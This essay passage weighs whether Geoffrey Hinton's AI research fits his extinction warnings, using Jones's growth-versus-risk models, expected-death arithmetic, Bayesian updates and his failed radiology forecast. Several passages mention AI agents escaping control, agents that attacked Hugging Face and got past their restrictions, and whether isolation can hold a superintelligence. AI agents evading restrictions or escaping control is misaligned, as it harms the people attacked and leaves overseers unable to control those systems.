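It is harder to tell whether Hinton already had doubts about AI during his 2022 work. If he changed his mind in early 2023, as he usually says, he came to regret Forward-Forward only in hindsight. But he told Lazarus that PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, had shocked him and led him to think digital intelligence might be a better form of intelligence. Google announced PaLM in April 2022 and included joke explanations among its examples. Hinton worked at Google but didn't say when he saw the model.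 If he saw it that spring, his doubts were growing for months while he prepared Forward-Forward.

Even so, growing doubts are not the same as knowing that the work was wrong. Forward-Forward was a brain-like alternative to the kind of learning that had started to frighten him, so continuing with it would not obviously have made the danger worse. On the present evidence, guilty regret doesn't fit his 2022 work, but some negligence might, especially if he was already worried that spring. Hinton doesn't appear to have applied his distinction to that year, and Zhao's question was about his whole career.

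### Should anyone worried about AI publish ideas about it?

Some people who fear superintelligence hold researchers to a much stricter standard. They argue that hardly anyone should publish ideas about AI, even ideas meant to make it safer. They reason, roughly, that building a superintelligence that cares about people is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on capabilities than on safety. Everyone can use a published idea, so on average it helps capabilities research more. Since they think the outcome depends on which side succeeds first, they conclude that publishing the idea does harm on balance, even if it also helps safety researchers.

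People who argue this way reject the usual defenses of publishing. They say that drawing attention to an idea that is already public can still spread it further, and that even a tiny effect makes things worse. They concede that safety researchers will make slower progress if they can't read each other's work, but say capabilities researchers will lose even more.

By that standard Hinton was clearly wrong to publish Forward-Forward, and nearly everything else too, including work on medical images.

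The standard is too strict, however. It treats even a tiny contribution to capabilities as wrong regardless of the benefits, and few people would accept such a rule for any other risk. It also underrates the safety benefits of openness. Hinton had to publish Forward-Forward before outsiders could discover that it falls behind as networks grow. Applied strictly, the standard would even restrict his warnings, since telling an audience which features make AI powerful also tells them what to build. A more modest and more defensible rule is that someone who fears superintelligence should hesitate before publishing an idea that could make general-purpose AI much more capable.

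Long after 2022, Hinton came close to breaking even the modest rule. Around the start of June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his explanation of how language models could become "hugely smarter without a lot more data". He said a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a new conclusion, and if that conclusion contradicts another of its beliefs, the contradiction can be used as a training signal.

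Suppose a model holds that Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Anna. From the first two beliefs it can work out that Anna is older than Carl, which contradicts the third. The model can therefore detect, without any new data, that at least one of the three is wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which belief to change, so a working method would need much more.

This is a better example of inconsistency than Forward-Forward in one respect, because it came after Hinton had raised the alarm. He described a way for language models to get much smarter about seven months after signing the call to prohibit superintelligence. But he also said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, "thinks the same thing", so at least one leading laboratory didn't need to hear it from him. Replaceability is therefore a good defence here, and any harm was probably close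 to zero, though the episode suggests that he still finds it hard not to share a good idea.

### Whether his conduct shows that the risk is tolerable

No one is known to have drawn the comforting conclusion either, though it is easy to imagine. Someone might answer Hinton's remark about the bus that nobody would board by saying that he spent his life building AI and was still improving it in his seventies, so he can't have thought it was all that dangerous.

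Hinton's continued work on AI would be reassuring only if he had weighed the risk and decided it was worth taking, but by his own account he ignored it.

Even if Hinton had decided carefully to continue his research, other people could learn little from that decision unless they knew what risk he had in mind. Gans describes a model by the economist Chad Jones in which AI makes people steadily richer but might kill them all. In some versions, people would comfortably continue with AI for decades if the risk were 1 percent a year, but would shut it down at once if the risk were 2 percent.

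Hinton was also badly placed to judge the risk on everyone's behalf. He got the pleasure of discovery and a good deal of money, while the danger was spread over eight billion people, most of them much younger than he was. There is truth in his joke to the Chicago students about dying before the end, because someone aged 76 can live with a risk that a 20-year-old might not accept.

Hinton's refusal to sign the 2023 petition for a six-month pause doesn't necessarily mean that he finds the risk acceptable. He gave Rothman his usual reason, competition with China. He said there were two approaches to AI, denial and stoicism, and he compared the urge to stop it with the first reaction to cancer, which is to ask how to cut it out. His second and third wives both died of cancer, and he had studied the statistics with his third wife, Jackie, before they chose her treatment. She stayed calm and made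 the best of the time she had, but that didn't mean her illness wasn't dangerous.

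## Whether a risk of this size obliges a researcher to stop

Getting from "AI might kill everyone" to "nobody should work on it" involves two separate decisions. Society has to decide whether AI development should go on at all, while a researcher decides only whether to add his own work to that of thousands of others. He could think that society ought to stop but that his quitting would change nothing, or that society should continue but that his own project is too dangerous.

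### An economist's model of society's choice

The model that Gans applied to Hinton's warning comes from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year that people use it. The United States has averaged about 2 percent for the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a fixed chance of killing everybody. People choose when to switch the AI off, and if they are still alive they keep the living standard they have reached. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

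δ × v(c) < g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes c. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is currently about 6.

At a risk of 1 percent a year, the next year of AI brings an expected loss of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 of a year's consumption and a gain of 0.10, so people should keep using it. At 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.12, which exceeds the gain, so they should switch the AI off at once. The loss equals the gain at a risk of 10/6, or about 1.7, percent a year. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

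Even at 1 percent, people would stop eventually, because the richer they get, the more they lose by dying. They stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ):

- If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. They would run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or 33 percent.
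- If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. They would stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, at a total risk of 4 percent.
- If γ is 3, they would stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

Most of what Gans reported matches the paper. At 2 percent a year people should stop immediately under all three assumptions, but his "many decades" of AI at 1 percent applies only when γ is 1. He also wrote that people would accept anything less than a 1 in 3 chance of extinction for a 50-fold rise in consumption. In the paper, 1 in 3 is the risk they have run by the time they choose to stop, not the most they would accept. With γ at 1, a 55-fold rise takes wellbeing from 6 to 10 on the model's scale, where death counts as zero. A single gamble for that rise would be worth taking at any risk up to 40 percent, since 0.6 × 10 = 6, the wellbeing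 people start with.

If Hinton's 10 to 20 percent referred to a single decade, the risk would be about 1.05 percent a year at the low end and about 2.2 percent at the high end. By Jones's rule, people should carry on at the low end and stop at the high end.

In Jones's other model, people take a single risk when they adopt the AI, rather than a risk every year. That is closer to Hinton's fear of a dangerous period when machines first overtake people. The table gives the highest chance of extinction, in percent, that people should accept.

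| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the limit, because consumption can do a person only so much good. Longer lives raise it a great deal. A person gains the same thing by escaping cancer as by escaping an AI disaster, so a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of extinction.

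Someone who accepts Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and sets γ at 2 or 3 should therefore reject AI if it only makes people richer, but accept it if it also halves the death rate. Hinton expects AI to do a lot for medicine, but halving the death rate in this model means doubling life expectancy to 200 years, far more than better diagnosis would achieve.

The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, since extinction also ends all future generations. Giving the future more weight doesn't settle the matter, though, because few people would act on advice that depends so heavily on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 3 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6 to 0.9 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 26.9 to 91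 percent if it does.

Nick Bostrom, who asked Hinton in 2015 why he was doing the research, now argues that people alive today should often accept a high risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", meaning ordinary ageing and disease. Unlike a patient who agrees to surgery, however, whoever builds superintelligence takes the risk for everyone. Bostrom also considers only people who already exist, and he warns in an online version of the paper that a final judgement would have to include other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

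Besides going ahead with AI or stopping, society can pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5 percent of national income a year. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 percent a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

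A laboratory can also slow down. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the main scenario, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control is 75 percent at full speed. It falls to 8 percent if the laboratory puts its computing power into safety first and then develops its models up to a year late. Customers then lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

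The plan works only if safety research is productive enough. Gan's scenario requires halving the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so this would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as that, no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline. Gan took the 75 percent figure and other key inputs from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

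### How much one researcher changes

All these models assume that somebody can switch AI development off or slow it down. A single researcher can't. He controls only the difference that his own work makes:

expected deaths = change in the probability of extinction × number of people alive

Work that raises the probability of human extinction by one in a million causes 8,000 expected deaths (0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 people alive). This is an average over possible outcomes. The work almost certainly makes no difference, but there is a one in a million chance that it kills everybody. A method that never works on large networks adds close to no expected deaths, however dangerous AI is in general.

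Hinton's 10 to 20 percent isn't part of this calculation, because it describes the combined effect of everyone's work. A researcher who puts the overall risk at 20 percent but whose work raises it by only a millionth of its size adds 1,600 expected deaths. A colleague who puts the risk at 1 percent but whose work raises it by a hundredth of its size adds 800,000, so the less worried colleague has 500 times as much reason to stop.

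How much a new learning method changes the probability of extinction depends on at least four guesses. Suppose the method has a 1 percent chance of working at scale, success would raise the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and there is a 90 percent chance that somebody else would have found the method just as soon. The work then raises the risk by 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one in a million. The fourth guess is the benefit to safety. If the work also taught safety researchers something that lowered the risk by two in a million, it would on balance save 8,000 expected lives rather than lose 8,000.

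A fair judgment of Forward-Forward relies on guesses that were reasonable in 2022, before anyone knew how it would perform at scale. Those guesses include some chance that it would benefit safety.

Replaceability is harder to apply than the example suggests, because the replacement usually comes later, so the researcher's real effect is to make the work happen sooner. Hinton guesses that AI would have arrived a week or two later without him. If a year's delay, well used, would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even a week's delay would save 8 billion × 0.01 / 52, or about 1.5 million expected lives.

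But delay would also mean deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI would halve that number, each week of delay would mean about 580,000 more deaths. On these figures the delay is still worthwhile. If a year's delay cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, however, a week's delay would save about 150,000 expected lives and do more harm than good. A modest change in a guess therefore reverses the answer, for a researcher as well as for society.

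A tiny share of the risk can still matter. If 100,000 people each raise the chance of extinction by one in a million, together they raise it by ten percentage points, or 800 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Each person's share is 8,000 expected deaths, which is hard to justify by curiosity.

The calculation is weak because nobody can tell whether a researcher's work changes the risk by one in a billion, one in a million or one in a thousand, a range that runs from eight expected deaths to eight million. Researchers who want to carry on and critics who want to condemn them can each choose guesses that support their view. That is a good reason to fall back on a simple rule, such as the modest one about hesitating before publishing. The calculation is still useful for showing which facts matter besides the size of the overall risk.

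### What others did

Many researchers have faced a version of this choice. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. If such a belief obliged people to stop, much of the field should have stopped in 2022. The field continued, but that may only show that people neglect their obligations.

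Yoshua Bengio, who shares Hinton's fears, moved from capabilities research to safety research. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. His choice shows that a worried researcher can change direction without leaving the field. The new work still carries risk, because a system that predicts well could also help people build more powerful agents. But it aims directly at making AI safer, whereas any safety benefit from Forward-Forward would have been a side effect. Bengio is also 16 years younger than Hinton, who was already close to retirement when he became alarmed.

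Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), the company has one goal and one product, and it published no research in its first two years. Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest $5 billion in a deal that would give the company about ten times as much computing power, 余 reports in *英伟达向伊利亚·苏茨克维尔的AI公司SSI投资数十亿美元* (2026). The company had raised a total of $7 billion by late August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

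Safe Superintelligence keeps its research to itself, which avoids giving useful ideas to its rivals but also prevents outsiders from checking whether its work is safe. The company is also trying to build superintelligence, which Hinton wants banned until it is safe. 余 adds that Sutskever favours a learning mechanism more like the human brain's. Hinton was looking for one too, but without billions of dollars to scale it up. If Sutskever succeeds, his work could raise or lower the probability of extinction far more than Forward-Forward did.

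Yann LeCun's choice to keep working on AI is the easiest to defend on his own terms. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He has also founded a company, AMI Labs. In October 2026 he said in Seoul that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, according to 박지은 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He also called for entirely new AI systems that understand their surroundings and predict what to do next, so that robots can do tasks they weren't trained for.

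LeCun is consistent, because he sees no danger and acts accordingly. But the expected harm of his work depends on how dangerous AI is, whatever he believes. If Hinton is right about the risk, a successful new design from LeCun could do far more harm than a learning method that never scaled. A researcher can be consistent and still endanger people, which is a reason not to treat inconsistency as the most serious fault.

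### Joining a careful company or slowing everyone down

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In his resignation post, he answered a question that people also ask about Hinton: why would anyone who believes AI could kill everybody keep building it? Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed no one else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

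He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed. Hubinger added that the company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He and Coxon could both be right about what to do, because their jobs were different. Better pretraining makes models more capable, while Hubinger's team works on keeping them under control. Someone else will probably do Coxon's old job, so his leaving may have slowed Anthropic very little. But his post had more than 115 million views within two days, according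 to Mills, and drew public support from colleagues who had stayed.

In November, Hinton put the general problem to Kennedy as a choice between joining a company like Anthropic, which worries about safety more than its competitors do, in the hope that it gets there first, and trying to slow everything down. He was glad that Anthropic was warning people, but he wasn't convinced that it should keep going in case China wins. He had expected a race with China since 2023, though that doesn't mean he approved of one.

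One can use the same calculation to answer his question. Suppose the risk of extinction is 8 percent if the careful company builds superintelligence first and 12 percent if a rival does. A researcher who raises the careful company's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.04, or 0.004 percentage points, which saves 320,000 expected lives. But a stronger competitor makes the others hurry. If that raises the overall risk by more than 0.004 percentage points, joining the careful company does more harm than good.

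The case for joining therefore holds only if the company is much safer than its rivals and its presence speeds them up very little. People inside a company are poorly placed to judge either. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps to justify pushing ahead. The case for slowing down is weaker if only the most careful company does it, because a less careful one could take the lead. Slowing down is thus a much better policy for governments, or for several companies acting together, than for one company alone.

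### Hinton's advice to young researchers

When students in Toronto asked Hinton for advice in October 2023, he told them to "work on AI safety". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports that he named Sutskever, then at OpenAI, among the people already doing so. In the same lecture he said his best guess was that AI would take over, but he still wanted young people to stay in the field and work on a different problem.

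Hinton explained his reasoning in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*. He told young researchers to compare how many people were making AI systems better with how many were trying to stop them from getting out of control, and asked, "Where could you make the most impact?" If 99 people work on capabilities and one works on safety, a newcomer adds about 1 percent to the first group but doubles the second. Doubling the group doesn't double its results, but the newcomer will probably still make more difference in safety, where people have had less time to solve the easier problems.

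Hinton was asking students to think about the difference their own work would make. By the same test, his research in 2022 seems to deserve a milder criticism than the charge of inconsistency. The main drawback of Forward-Forward was probably that it took up the time of one of the most influential people in AI when few researchers were working on how to control it. But he could have acted on that only if he had taken the danger seriously sooner, and by his own account he began to do so only months before he retired.

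## Whether his conduct and record should affect belief in the warning

Even if Hinton should have stopped his research sooner, AI could still be as dangerous as he says. If a doctor who smokes warns a patient that smoking causes lung cancer, the patient can fairly call the doctor a hypocrite, but the doctor's habit doesn't change what smoke does to lungs. Philosophers use the term *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", for rejecting an argument because the speaker doesn't live by it.

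Conduct matters more when listeners have to take the speaker's word. If a chef tells the waiters that the oysters are off and then eats a plateful, the waiters have reason to suspect that he was joking or wasn't very sure.

### How much the research says about his sincerity

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how much a person's conduct should count. Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener is 80 percent sure Hinton sincerely believes his warning. The listener thinks a sincere believer would keep researching 60 percent of the time, since the work is absorbing and others would do it anyway, and that someone who didn't sincerely believe the warning would do so 90 percent of the time. After learning that Hinton kept researching, the listener should be about 73 percent sure that he sincerely believes it.

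- The chance that he is sincere and kept researching is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- The chance that he is not sincere and kept researching is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- The chance that he is sincere, given that he kept researching, is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.18), or about 73 percent.

The figure falls only a little because many sincere people would have carried on too. It would fall below one half only if the listener thought that fewer than 22.5 percent of sincere people would have done so.

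The calculation also assumes that Hinton held the belief while he was doing the research. If he formed it afterwards, as he usually says, he had no such belief to act on at the time, and the 60 percent should also be 90 percent. The research is then not evidence either way, and the figure stays at 80 percent. If there is an even chance that the research came before the belief, believers would have carried on 75 percent of the time, and the answer is about 77 percent.

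Anyone who counts the research against Hinton should also count what he did after May 2023, when he stopped publishing learning methods and started warning people. On the original figures, 40 percent of researchers who believed the warning would stop publishing, compared with 10 percent of those who didn't, so a listener who was 80 percent sure of his sincerity would become 94 percent sure. That increase is too large, because he was 75 and retiring anyway. If 90 percent of believers his age would stop, and 70 percent of others, the listener would become only 84 percent sure.

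Doubts about Hinton's sincerity should also have a limited effect on how dangerous people think AI is. Suppose a listener would put the risk of extinction at 10 percent if Hinton means what he says and 5 percent if he doesn't. If the listener goes from 80 to 73 percent sure that he means it, their overall estimate falls from 9 percent to 8.65 percent.

Hinton calls his own figures a wild guess, so he hasn't claimed much confidence in them. This weakens another possible reading of his research, that he is sincere but less confident than he sounds.

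### Radiology

Hinton's record as a forecaster gives better grounds for doubt, and critics usually start with radiology. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, which the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. According to MRIquestions' *is the singularity near*, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that "it might be ten years". Gans, who was in the room, dated the remark to 2017 in his first post on Hinton's warnings but to 2016 in a later one.

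Retellings of Hinton's radiology prediction tend to leave out the ten years and make the rest stronger. WCBM's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) says Hinton predicted that radiology would cease to be a profession within five years. He predicted only that machines would do better than radiologists. But he also told people to stop training radiologists, which makes little sense unless the job is about to disappear, so the exaggeration isn't large.

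Radiology jobs did not disappear. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez cites Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, who said that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10 percent in ten years and that there was still a "huge shortage". In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places that year, according to figures that Gans quotes.

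In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Mike Jones (2026) contrasts the 2016 remark with a shortfall of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. This particular shortage doesn't count against Hinton, because his advice was about the doctors who interpret the images, not the technologists who take them.

It is harder to say how good machines have become at reading scans. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explains that most radiology models answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows nodules in the lungs. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Kay Wu writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) that by September 2026 AI systems could measure tumours and flag findings that doctors might miss, and some could draft a preliminary interpretation.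 Wu still wants doctors to learn to read scans, because they can't safely hand over a task unless they can tell when the machine is wrong.

The number of radiology jobs is a poor measure of what deep learning can do, because Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. A commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed a fairer test: whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, apart from any legal requirement for a trained doctor. Hinton's prediction fails that test as well, since radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures.

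Hinton has admitted that his prediction about radiologists was mistaken, though his account of the mistake has changed. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview quoted by WCBM, he called the prediction "way early" and said he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and spent his days interpreting scans. He had also overlooked that hospitals do more scans when scans get cheaper.

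A rough calculation shows how much those two oversights matter. Gans says diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. If AI did all of it and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need a third fewer radiologists. But if cheaper readings led to 50 percent more scans, and the rest of the work grew in step, hospitals would need 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 times as many radiologists, the same number as before.

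Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what AI can do with an image, which was within his expertise, from his advice about training doctors, which depended on much outside it. The same distinction applies to the extinction warning. Hinton is well qualified to judge whether machines will outthink people. He has no special knowledge of whether governments will act in time, how companies will use the machines or whether staff will switch off a system that misbehaves, and he was badly wrong about such questions in 2016. Other AI experts may share this weakness. Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, another leading researcher, were on stage with Hinton in 2016, and Gans doesn't recall anyone objecting. Agreement among AI researchers about how AI will affect society is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

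Gans also compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Their job was clearly at risk from AI, so the fact that they still have it should make people more confident that AI won't displace humans. That is a reasonable inference about jobs in the near future, but it is little evidence about extinction. Radiologists stayed in work because AI could do only part of their job and the rules required a doctor. A superintelligence could do nearly all the mental work. One economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs were reasonably safe unless AI made a "quantum leap" to something like general intelligence, which is the leap Hinton is worried about.

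### Huang's attack

Jensen Huang also cited radiology as an example when he criticised predictions about AI on an episode of the *Ezra Klein Show* released on 23 September 2026. Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, and *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his reply: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Huang called such predictions "hurtful" and said they could scare young people out of going to college. He also said that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, which he said had all been wrong.

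Hinton has plainly not been wrong about everything. He spent decades predicting that neural networks would work, and they are the reason AI companies buy Nvidia's chips. Huang also tends to treat everyone who worries about AI as one forecaster. At a conference earlier that month, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he listed failed predictions, including the end of radiologists, AI writing 90 percent of code within a year, half of entry-level jobs vanishing within nine months, and models supposedly too dangerous to release. Hinton should answer for the radiology prediction, but not for everything other worried people have said.

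Huang is right that the 10 to 20 percent isn't a scientific measurement, and Hinton agrees. Scribner notes that a month before the podcast, Hinton told CNN there wasn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. But Huang makes predictions too. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Zero is a much stronger claim than 10 percent because it rules the event out, and under Bayes' rule no evidence could raise it. However, the two men may disagree less than it seems, because Huang's figure runs only to 2030, while the 10 percent that Hinton accepted on *Newsnight* covers ten years.

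Nobody can yet say that the extinction estimate was wrong, and even another ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose someone thinks a 10 percent risk over ten years and a zero risk are equally likely to be correct. Survival has a 90 percent chance under the first estimate and a 100 percent chance under the second. If humanity survives the ten years, the probability that the 10 percent estimate is correct falls from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47 percent. This is a defense of Hinton against Huang's complaint, but it also means that people can't test his most important forecast while there is still time to act on it.

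His prediction of a serious accident is easier to check. Kennedy's November 2026 headline referred to an AI "Chernobyl", and Hinton has said that a large-scale incident could happen in 2026 or 2027. If no such incident has happened by the end of 2027, that should count against him, but only a little, because he said "could".

Huang's more substantial argument on the podcast, in 华尔街见闻's account, was that AI is software with an objective and no will of its own, so engineers can make it safe by isolating it. He said a company that thinks it has lost control of its product should not release it until it has regained control. He also said Nvidia devotes 80 percent of its research effort to checking its designs, while AI laboratories devote about 80 percent to making models more capable, and he wants them to gradually reverse that balance.

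Hinton would probably welcome most of that, since he has asked for far more safety research and signed a letter calling for the isolation of dangerous models. His argument doesn't need AI to have a will, either, as his comparison with a chess computer showed. His main disagreement with Huang is about whether isolation will hold against a system cleverer than the people guarding it. Huang's position requires the engineering to work every time, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got past their restrictions even though they were well short of superintelligence.

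### Hinton's answer

Hinton replied in the *Guardian* on 13 October. He compared AI to a bus that might crash, and said that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of AI agents escaping control or learning to communicate with each other. "And it's all happened," he said, as Constantin reports.

This is partly fair. According to Gans's first post, Hinton was worried in May 2023 about people letting AI systems run code they had written themselves. By the summer of 2026, AI agents were running their own code and attacking other companies' computers. But these incidents support only his account of how people could lose control of AI. They are not a small version of extinction, and someone could have predicted all of them while expecting people to fix the problem.

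He also told the *Guardian* that "you don't get a second chance" if AI takes over. Federalna's *Kum umjetne inteligencije* (2026), a Bosnian report of the interview, adds that he accepts neither side can be sure what will happen, but thinks this is no excuse for doing nothing. That is a sound reason to take precautions against a risk nobody can measure, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to give up for them. Acting on a mistaken forecast can also do harm. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, today's shortage would be much worse.

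### The predictions that came true

Hinton's great success as a forecaster was his bet on neural networks. He kept working on them through two "AI winters", periods when interest and funding dried up. Federalna reports that as late as 2009, a reviewer told Bengio that his paper did not belong at a machine learning conference because it was about neural networks. Three years later, AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin.

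Hinton's bet on neural networks deserves more weight than a lucky guess, because he backed it with his career and gave his reasons in advance. He told the *Guardian* that he and his colleagues believed machines could do remarkable things if researchers discovered how the brain learns, made machines learn the same way and had enough computing power. He was right about the computing power, but the networks succeeded with backpropagation, which he now thinks is probably not how the brain learns. His prediction therefore came true partly for a different reason from the one he gave.

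Selection is also a problem, because many scientists spend their lives on unpopular ideas and the public mostly hears about the few who turn out to be right. If a hundred researchers each back a different idea with a 1 percent chance of success, on average one of them will succeed and seem to have had exceptional foresight. Hinton's judgement was surely better than theirs, but one success, however large, can't show how much better.

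Hinton expected AI to advance faster in radiology than it did, but he now thinks he placed machines smarter than people too far in the future. These opposite errors make it harder to call him a habitual alarmist. They also mean that people can't correct his forecasts just by adding a few years.

Hinton's record of prediction is best on what neural networks can learn to do, mixed on how soon they will do it, and poor on how their abilities will affect a profession with its own rules and customers. Someone who accepts this should give his opinion a good deal of weight on whether superintelligence is possible, less on when it will arrive, and not much on whether society will cope.

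### Experts who disagree

Some people who know Hinton's work well are less worried. One is his former protégé Nick Frosst, co-founder of the language model company Cohere, who appeared with him at the University of Toronto in June 2025. The university's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* reports that they disagreed about what language models are. Hinton said the models understand language, can have subjective experience and are "quite close" to people in consciousness. Frosst called them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". He agreed that AI safety matters, but disagreed with Hinton about how large the risks are and what form they would take.

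Hinton could be wrong about subjective experience and still be right about the danger, because the subgoal argument doesn't require a system to feel anything. Whether the models understand what they read matters more to the warning, because a system that only repeats phrases could hardly plan a takeover.

Frosst's disagreement is useful evidence because he can't have dismissed Hinton's ideas out of ignorance. He does sell language models, which gives him a financial reason to play down the danger. But this objection is about the speaker and has the same limits as the charge that Hinton is inconsistent. It justifies trusting Frosst's estimate a little less, but not ignoring what he says about the models.

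Prizes don't settle whether to believe Hinton's warning. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for 2018, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fear that AI could cause human extinction, and Yann LeCun does not. Anyone who believes Hinton because of his award needs a reason to discount LeCun's.

### What doesn't depend on trusting him

Much of the warning would be just as strong if an unknown student had written it. Anyone can check the subgoal argument for holes. The advantage identical copies have in pooling what they learn is a matter of arithmetic. The agents' attack on Hugging Face happened whether or not Hinton is a good forecaster. His research in 2022, his mistake about radiologists and his Nobel Prize have no bearing on these points.

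Hinton's expertise matters more when he says that digital systems may learn better than the brain does. Few people have worked on both for so long, and outsiders would struggle to judge the comparison. But outsiders can increasingly look at what AI systems do instead of asking Hinton what those systems will be able to do.

Whether to accept Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent extinction risk depends almost entirely on trust in him. He reached it by lowering his own, higher estimate to account for other people's views, and he has not published a calculation that anyone could check. Even a reader who trusts him completely has only what he calls a guess. A reader who distrusts him can disregard the number but still has to answer his arguments.
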